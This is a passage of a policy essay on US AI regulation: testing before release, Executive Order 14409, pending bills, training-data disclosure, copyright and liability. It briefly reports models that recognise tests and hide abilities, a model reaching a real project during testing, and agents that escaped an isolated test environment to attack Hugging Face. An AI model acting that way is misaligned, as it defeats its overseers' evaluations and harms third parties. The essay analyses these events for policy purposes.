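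Officials can therefore learn more from a bad result than from a good one. Tests of what a model can do are probably more trustworthy than tests of what it will choose to do, though a model that recognises a test could also hide an ability. This is a problem for drug-style approval. If the developer must prove that its model is safe and no test can prove it, the regulator must either refuse every powerful model or accept something less than proof. *Certified Safe* counts reliable experiments and a complete list of requirements among the main unsolved challenges, and includes better testing methods in its urgent recommendations. Compulsory testing does not require proof of safety, so it is worth having even if it catches only some of the dangerous models.

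Review just before release can also come too late. Mythos 5 reached a real project during a test, and a company may use a model internally for months before selling it. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders to require independent audits both before companies deploy a model internally and before they release it. *Certified Safe* proposes starting review before training, partly because thieves could steal a model that its developer never meant to release.

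### Executive Order 14409

The federal government's own scheme is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests to measure how well AI models can carry out advanced computer attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

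A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", who get it early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days end when these partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does. Another clause rules out using this part of the order to require a licence, clearance or permit to release a model.

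These tests are meant to find dangers like Heron's ability to break into hospital computer systems. But its developer could decline to take part, or could take part and release the model despite bad results. The tests also wouldn't cover most of the harms on Marcus's list, so a model that invents facts and gives ballet dancers lower scores could still pass.

The White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in May. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that it cancelled the ceremony after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The May draft gave examiners up to 90 days of access to each model, up to 60 days more than the signed order. Like the signed order, it was voluntary and gave them no veto. It also ruled out compulsory licensing, although some officials had talked about an "FDA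 for AI".

Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worried instead that officials would use a nominally voluntary scheme to gain control over how companies develop AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray also warns that voluntary schemes tend to become expectations when most of an industry joins them. Both critics could be right, because a company might feel unable to refuse the tests but still be free to ignore the results.

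The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a narrower criticism, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. The federation would bring in research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments. These centres don't depend on developers for funding, and officials would still make the final decision.

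The FDA also sets standards and applies them, so combining the two jobs can't be the whole problem. But drug companies and outside scientists can read the FDA's requirements and argue about them. Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet the NSA's secret threshold, and that the public can't comment on it. Secrecy has some justification, because a published test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to score low. An outside checker with security clearance would be a reasonable compromise.

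### Bills to make review compulsory

As of 4 December 2026, no federal law required anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has written its own bill that would require independent testing and ban the most dangerous systems. Members of Congress have several other proposals.

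Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in September 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days and would fine companies that don't comply at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The tests would include red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses.

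It is less clear whether a developer would have to pass the tests or only take them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on selling a system until it meets the bill's safety criteria, which sounds like approval. But according to AGORA's copy of the bill (2025), the programme's stated purpose is to supply Congress with data for later decisions. The bill also calls for a plan for permanent oversight that would recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements, according to the text on Congress.wiki. Such a plan would be less necessary if developers already had to pass the tests before release, so compulsory testing seems the better description.

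In 2023, Hawley preferred lawsuits to an agency. By September 2026, he and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on federal testing and writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Three other senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were discussing a power to block the release of models that the government considers unsafe. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that a company could challenge such a decision in federal court. A power to block releases is weaker than a requirement for approval, although both can keep a model off the market. Officials would have to notice that Heron was dangerous, decide to block it and defend that decision if the company challenged it. If they were unsure or busy, Heron would be released.

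The negotiators were also considering ways to put some of the burden on the developer. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable". The definition matters because a company could take every step its competitors take and still release something dangerous.

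Nobody had published the bill's text by mid-September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispute over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Trump had also suggested he would not sign new AI rules, because he thought existing powers were adequate.

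The newest proposal comes from the House, where Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act would require safety frameworks (developers' written plans for managing risk), incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties for violations. In an emergency, the government could stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger". States could add stricter rules, whereas the Senate draft would stop them from enforcing their own laws on certain risks.

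Maloy describes the aim much as Marcus did to Hendrix. She wants companies to "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. But as the sponsors describe their proposal, a developer that had done this work poorly could still release its system unless the danger was immediate.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. If he is right, the draft illustrates why Marcus doesn't want the companies to write the rules.

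### Recalling AI agents

Marcus's position in 2026 is stricter than the sentence he offered Hendrix. He still rejects self-regulation, and the wording he borrowed from Anthony Aguirre amounts to requiring approval, with the burden of proof on the developer. No proposal from Congress clearly goes that far. Models that recognise when they are being tested would also make Aguirre's standard hard to meet, because it requires high assurance of human control, and a good test result can't provide that by itself.

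He has also called for companies to recall open-ended AI agents, which carry out broad tasks on their own. In 2023 he wanted an agency with the power to order recalls, and he is now applying the idea to a whole class of products already in use.

One advantage of a recall over review before release is that officials can act on what agents have done, such as that summer's attacks on Hugging Face, instead of having to predict it. The drawback is that somebody has already been harmed. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect Massengill's medicine, and they recovered the remaining 234 gallons after it had killed more than 100 people.

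Recalling an agent would be easier in some ways, because a company that runs one on its own computers can switch it off for everybody at once. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded and run themselves. "Open-ended" also needs a definition. Marcus's recall presumably wouldn't cover an agent that only books meeting rooms, and presumably would cover one that can browse the internet, write programs and run them, but many products fall between the two. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act might cover an agent that is carrying out an attack, but it would be a poor fit for Marcus's recall, which would also withdraw agents that have not yet caused any harm.

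## Disclosure of training data and liability for harm

Marcus also considered making transparency his only demand. He wanted companies to publish a "manifest" of what they had trained on, so that somebody could work out how to compensate the artists and writers. He told Hendrix that OpenAI had more or less said to the British House of Lords that it couldn't build its software without using other people's work for free. Marcus thought this was untrue, because OpenAI could pay for licences.

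A company could publish a list of its training data, since it gathered the data. Attribution, or tracing a single output to its sources, is harder. Marcus said generative AI "literally cannot" do it, because the software breaks its training material into small pieces and combines them in statistically probable ways without recording where each piece came from.

Marcus and Reid Southen, a film concept artist, had described one consequence in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. When they asked image generators for something like an Italian plumber, the generators produced Mario, the Nintendo character. Marcus said a human artist would avoid this for fear of losing the job. Anyone can recognise Mario, but if the picture copies a little-known photographer's work, the user may publish it in good faith and the photographer may then sue.

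"Literally cannot" was too strong, at least for close copies. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data of the institute's own models that match an answer word for word. The tool misses paraphrases, and a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. Outsiders can check the matches because the institute publishes its data. A company that keeps its data secret could still run a similar search itself.

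A manifest would be less useful for hiring software, which Marcus complained nobody could audit. A list of old job applications doesn't show how the software will treat a new one. A more direct test would be to submit two applications that differ only in that one mentions ballet, and compare the scores. An auditor would need access to the software for this test, but not to its training data. New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. These audits compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, so they could easily miss a bias against dancers.

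### From disclosure to payment

Marcus didn't spell out how a list would get artists paid. The reasoning seems to need five claims:

1. AI companies train on copyrighted work, usually without paying for it.
2. An artist who wants payment has to show that a company used her work.
3. Often only the company knows what it used.
4. A published list would let her find out.
5. A company that used her work owes her money.

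The first four are fairly safe, and one lawsuit shows how useful a list can be. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, because it had downloaded copies from pirate libraries. The lawyers drew up a list of the books, which authors could search for their own work before filing claims.

The fifth claim is in dispute. American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use", depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated ones was not, so the settlement paid authors for piracy, not for training. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, though he thought that training without permission would often be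 illegal because it could flood the market with competing works. In September 2026 the Justice Department sided with OpenAI against The New York Times in their copyright fight, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

If training is fair use, an artist could find her name on a list of training data and still be owed nothing. Congress could change that. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from training on copyrighted works without permission and let creators sue, according to Hawley's office. A picture that copies a protected character such as Mario may infringe copyright even if the training was legal, and Nintendo can recognize the copy without seeing the list. People whose work helped train a model but never visibly appears in its output need Marcus's list most, but they also have the weakest claim under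 present law.

It is also unclear how much they would get. If companies split a billion dollars equally across five billion pictures, they would pay twenty cents per picture. Paying more for the pictures that mattered most would require the kind of attribution that Marcus says doesn't exist.

PYMNTS reports that developers resist disclosure because identifying tens of millions of works is costly and complicated, and because they fear lawsuits from the owners. The fear of lawsuits is a poor reason for secrecy, since developers who cite it concede that some owners may have a case. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason, because a competitor could learn a lot from an exact list, particularly if it showed how much of each source a company used. Elon Musk's company xAI made this objection when it sued California in December 2025 over the state's training-data law.

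One federal bill would let copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work without making the developer show competitors its full list of training data. Owners could subpoena the developer's records, and if it didn't comply, a court would presume that it had used the work unless it proved otherwise, according to The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*. Courts could punish requests made in bad faith. But an owner would have to suspect a particular developer first.

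### What companies must disclose now

California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a general summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether it contains copyrighted work. The European Union's AI Act has required a "sufficiently detailed summary" for new general-purpose models since August 2025, while models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the requirement in August 2026. Under the EU's template, larger companies must name the top tenth of the websites they copied from, by amount of content taken. An illustrator might learn from this that a company had copied from the site that hosts her portfolio, but not whether it took her pictures.

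Congress has so far only made proposals. Four senators from both parties, Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act in September 2026, according to a release from Britt carried by Targeted News Service. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the act's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. A House bill from March expressly covers training data. According to Representative Jacobs's office (2026), it would direct the FTC to set disclosure standards for powerful models, including a summary of the data used and whether the company collects users' data. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would fine companies that fail to disclose the copyrighted works they used, which is closer to the manifest Marcus asked for.

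TechNet, an industry group, supports federal transparency rules. But companies might be wary of letting the FTC write them, because critics call the agency politicised, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. That worry has grown more reasonable since the *Slaughter* ruling, which lets the president dismiss the FTC's members at will.

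### Making the company pay

Disclosure can show victims what happened, but they also need someone to hold responsible. Liability most directly addresses Marcus's complaint about companies that leave others to pay for the harm.

Suppose the maker of Heron, the imaginary model that will help a stranger break into a hospital's computers, could fix the flaw for $10 million, and that leaving it alone would cost hospitals $30 million. The company saves money by doing nothing if the hospitals bear that loss, but the repair is cheaper if the company has to pay them in full. Full liability would therefore give the company a financial reason to fix Heron even if no official knew about the flaw or how to repair it.

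But suppose hospitals recover only a fifth of their losses, because most never learn which model the attacker used or can't prove it. The company then expects to pay $6 million and is again better off doing nothing. Large fines or extra damages could make up the difference, but they would not help with a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, because the company couldn't pay.

### When a chatbot accuses someone

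Marcus saw a gap in defamation law because a machine has no intent. American courts do consider fault, but the standard depends on the victim. A public figure has to show that whoever made the statement knew it was false or recklessly ignored the likelihood that it was. A private person usually has to show at least negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A court can apply these standards to the company that runs a chatbot, even though they make little sense for the chatbot itself.

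A Georgia trial court did this in May 2025, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled from a gun-rights group, though the suit had nothing to do with him. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and didn't publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

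Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, for three separate reasons. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and what Riehl knew. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, nor that it had knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood, as he had to prove because he was a public figure. He was also not entitled to damages, because he conceded that he had suffered no actual harm.

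The court could decide the case despite the machine's lack of intent because it looked at what OpenAI had done and what its staff knew. The legal gap is therefore narrower than Marcus feared, but the court's reasoning could still leave future victims without a remedy. The warnings told Riehl to be careful, but it was Walters whose reputation was at risk. If a warning to users were always enough to avoid liability, companies could protect themselves cheaply while other people were harmed by the mistakes.

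On negligence, the judge noted OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and found no evidence that it had fallen short of what a reasonable developer would do. Walters would have found negligence easier to prove if a law or regulator had defined that standard.

The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a victim whose employer believed a false accusation would have a stronger case. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August, before any court ruled on whether it was at fault.

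### Hawley's question

At the 2023 hearing, Hawley wanted Congress to make such lawsuits easier. After warning that companies would gain control of a regulatory agency, he asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He suggested that Congress could create a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI, including people given false medical or election information, and let them bring class actions. Altman thought people could already sue under other laws, but agreed that clearer rules would be good.

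Marcus objected that Hawley's plan would make a lot of lawyers wealthy and would be too slow. Hawley asked whether he really thought it would be slower than Congress. Marcus answered, "Yes, I do. In some ways", and said that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful and asked how IBM would like to be sued for $100 billion. Marcus said he was not asking to take litigation "off the table".

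He also listed gaps in existing law, which he said deals with individual false statements but not with somebody who produces billions of them. Nobody was sure whether Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also protects the makers of chatbots. These gaps are a stronger argument than the one about delay. Hawley was right that a company that expects to lose may change its product long before a verdict, but uncertainty about the law makes the outcome harder to predict. Still, Congress could close many of the gaps by passing a better liability law, as Hawley proposed. Large numbers of false political posts would remain a problem because the harm is spread over millions of voters, none of whom could easily show a personal loss.

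The question of liability came up again in September 2026, when David Sacks, the investor and former White House AI adviser, promoted an interview in which Joe Lonsdale, another investor, called for liability and attacked regulation. Marcus (2026) replied on 17 September in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*. He agreed with the call for liability but said the case against regulation didn't follow from it. He wrote that aviation has and needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added the examples of cars, drugs and financial services, where government sets standards and investigates incidents as well as allowing lawsuits.

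The liability-first view also has supporters in government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making AI's creators liable was the best guarantee of safety, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). This view has some merit, because a regulator has to guess which precautions are worth taking, while a liable company can use its own knowledge to find the cheapest one that works. Industry would also find it harder to capture a jury than an agency.

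Aviation is still a good example for Marcus. After the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the victims' families sued Boeing. The FAA's approval had not prevented the crashes, and the lawsuits could not undo them, so relying on either alone would have been a mistake. Regulation and lawsuits can also make each other work better, because a judge can measure a company against a regulator's safety standard, and evidence from a lawsuit can reveal a danger the regulator missed.

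Marcus called liability "pointless" without the right regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the history of the common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, calling this system "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new situations. He thought state law on injuries and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases over AI. He was more worried about criminal law, because prosecutors may have to prove intent.

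### The Hawley-Murphy bill

About 700 of OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face after escaping a supposedly isolated test environment, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The attack shows why intent matters, because the main federal hacking law requires proof of it, and it may be impossible to find a person who intended what an agent did. Gabriel Weil, a Houston law professor whom Stanciuc quotes, says there may be nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

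Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act to change this. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make both operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. It would amend the hacking law with a separate test for each, according to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack, and had not taken reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

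The two tests help decide whether to blame the company that built a model or the business that used it, a question that troubled the legal experts in Stanciuc's report. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was both the builder and the user. OpenAI would have struggled to deny knowing that its agents could hack, so a case like that would probably depend on whether its isolated environment was a reasonable precaution.

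Republicans at a hearing on 30 September were less enthusiastic than Hawley about new rules. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed that the United States must not fall behind China. That objection is weaker against the Hawley-Murphy bill than against licensing or a ban, because the bill wouldn't require developers to get permission to build anything. Still, a company afraid of prosecution might delay releasing a useful agent while it added safeguards.

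The criminal penalties are a harder problem. Murphy said that executives might even go to prison, yet a developer could break the law by failing to notice what it should have noticed. Criminal law usually requires more than carelessness to imprison someone, and "reasonable precautions" is a vague standard for an industry whose methods change every few months. A judge can work with a vague standard when the penalty is money, but Congress ought to require at least recklessness for a prison sentence. Roll Call's description of Hawley's plans did mention "reckless design", but the developer test in the Taiwanese report is easier for a prosecutor to meet.

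Liability is also difficult to apply to models that anyone can download, because users can remove their safeguards. A court would have to decide whether removable safeguards were a reasonable precaution. If it decided they were not, developers might stop releasing such models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban downloadable models, arguing that they strengthen defences against attack and make AI more transparent.

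Ohm urged Congress to go further than the bill in civil cases and adopt strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would do this and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Strict liability fits Marcus's factory comparison best, because the people downstream are just as sick if the factory owner took reasonable care. If Congress had applied it to defamation, Walters would not have had to prove negligence, though he would still have had no losses to recover.

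The comparison fits less well when a criminal misuses the product, as when the stranger uses Heron to attack the hospital. A developer that had to pay for all the damage might withdraw a coding tool that thousands of honest customers need, but if it owed nothing, the hospital could only sue a criminal who has probably disappeared. A court could divide the loss according to how easily each side might have prevented it, but it would need to know what the developer's tests had shown before the release.
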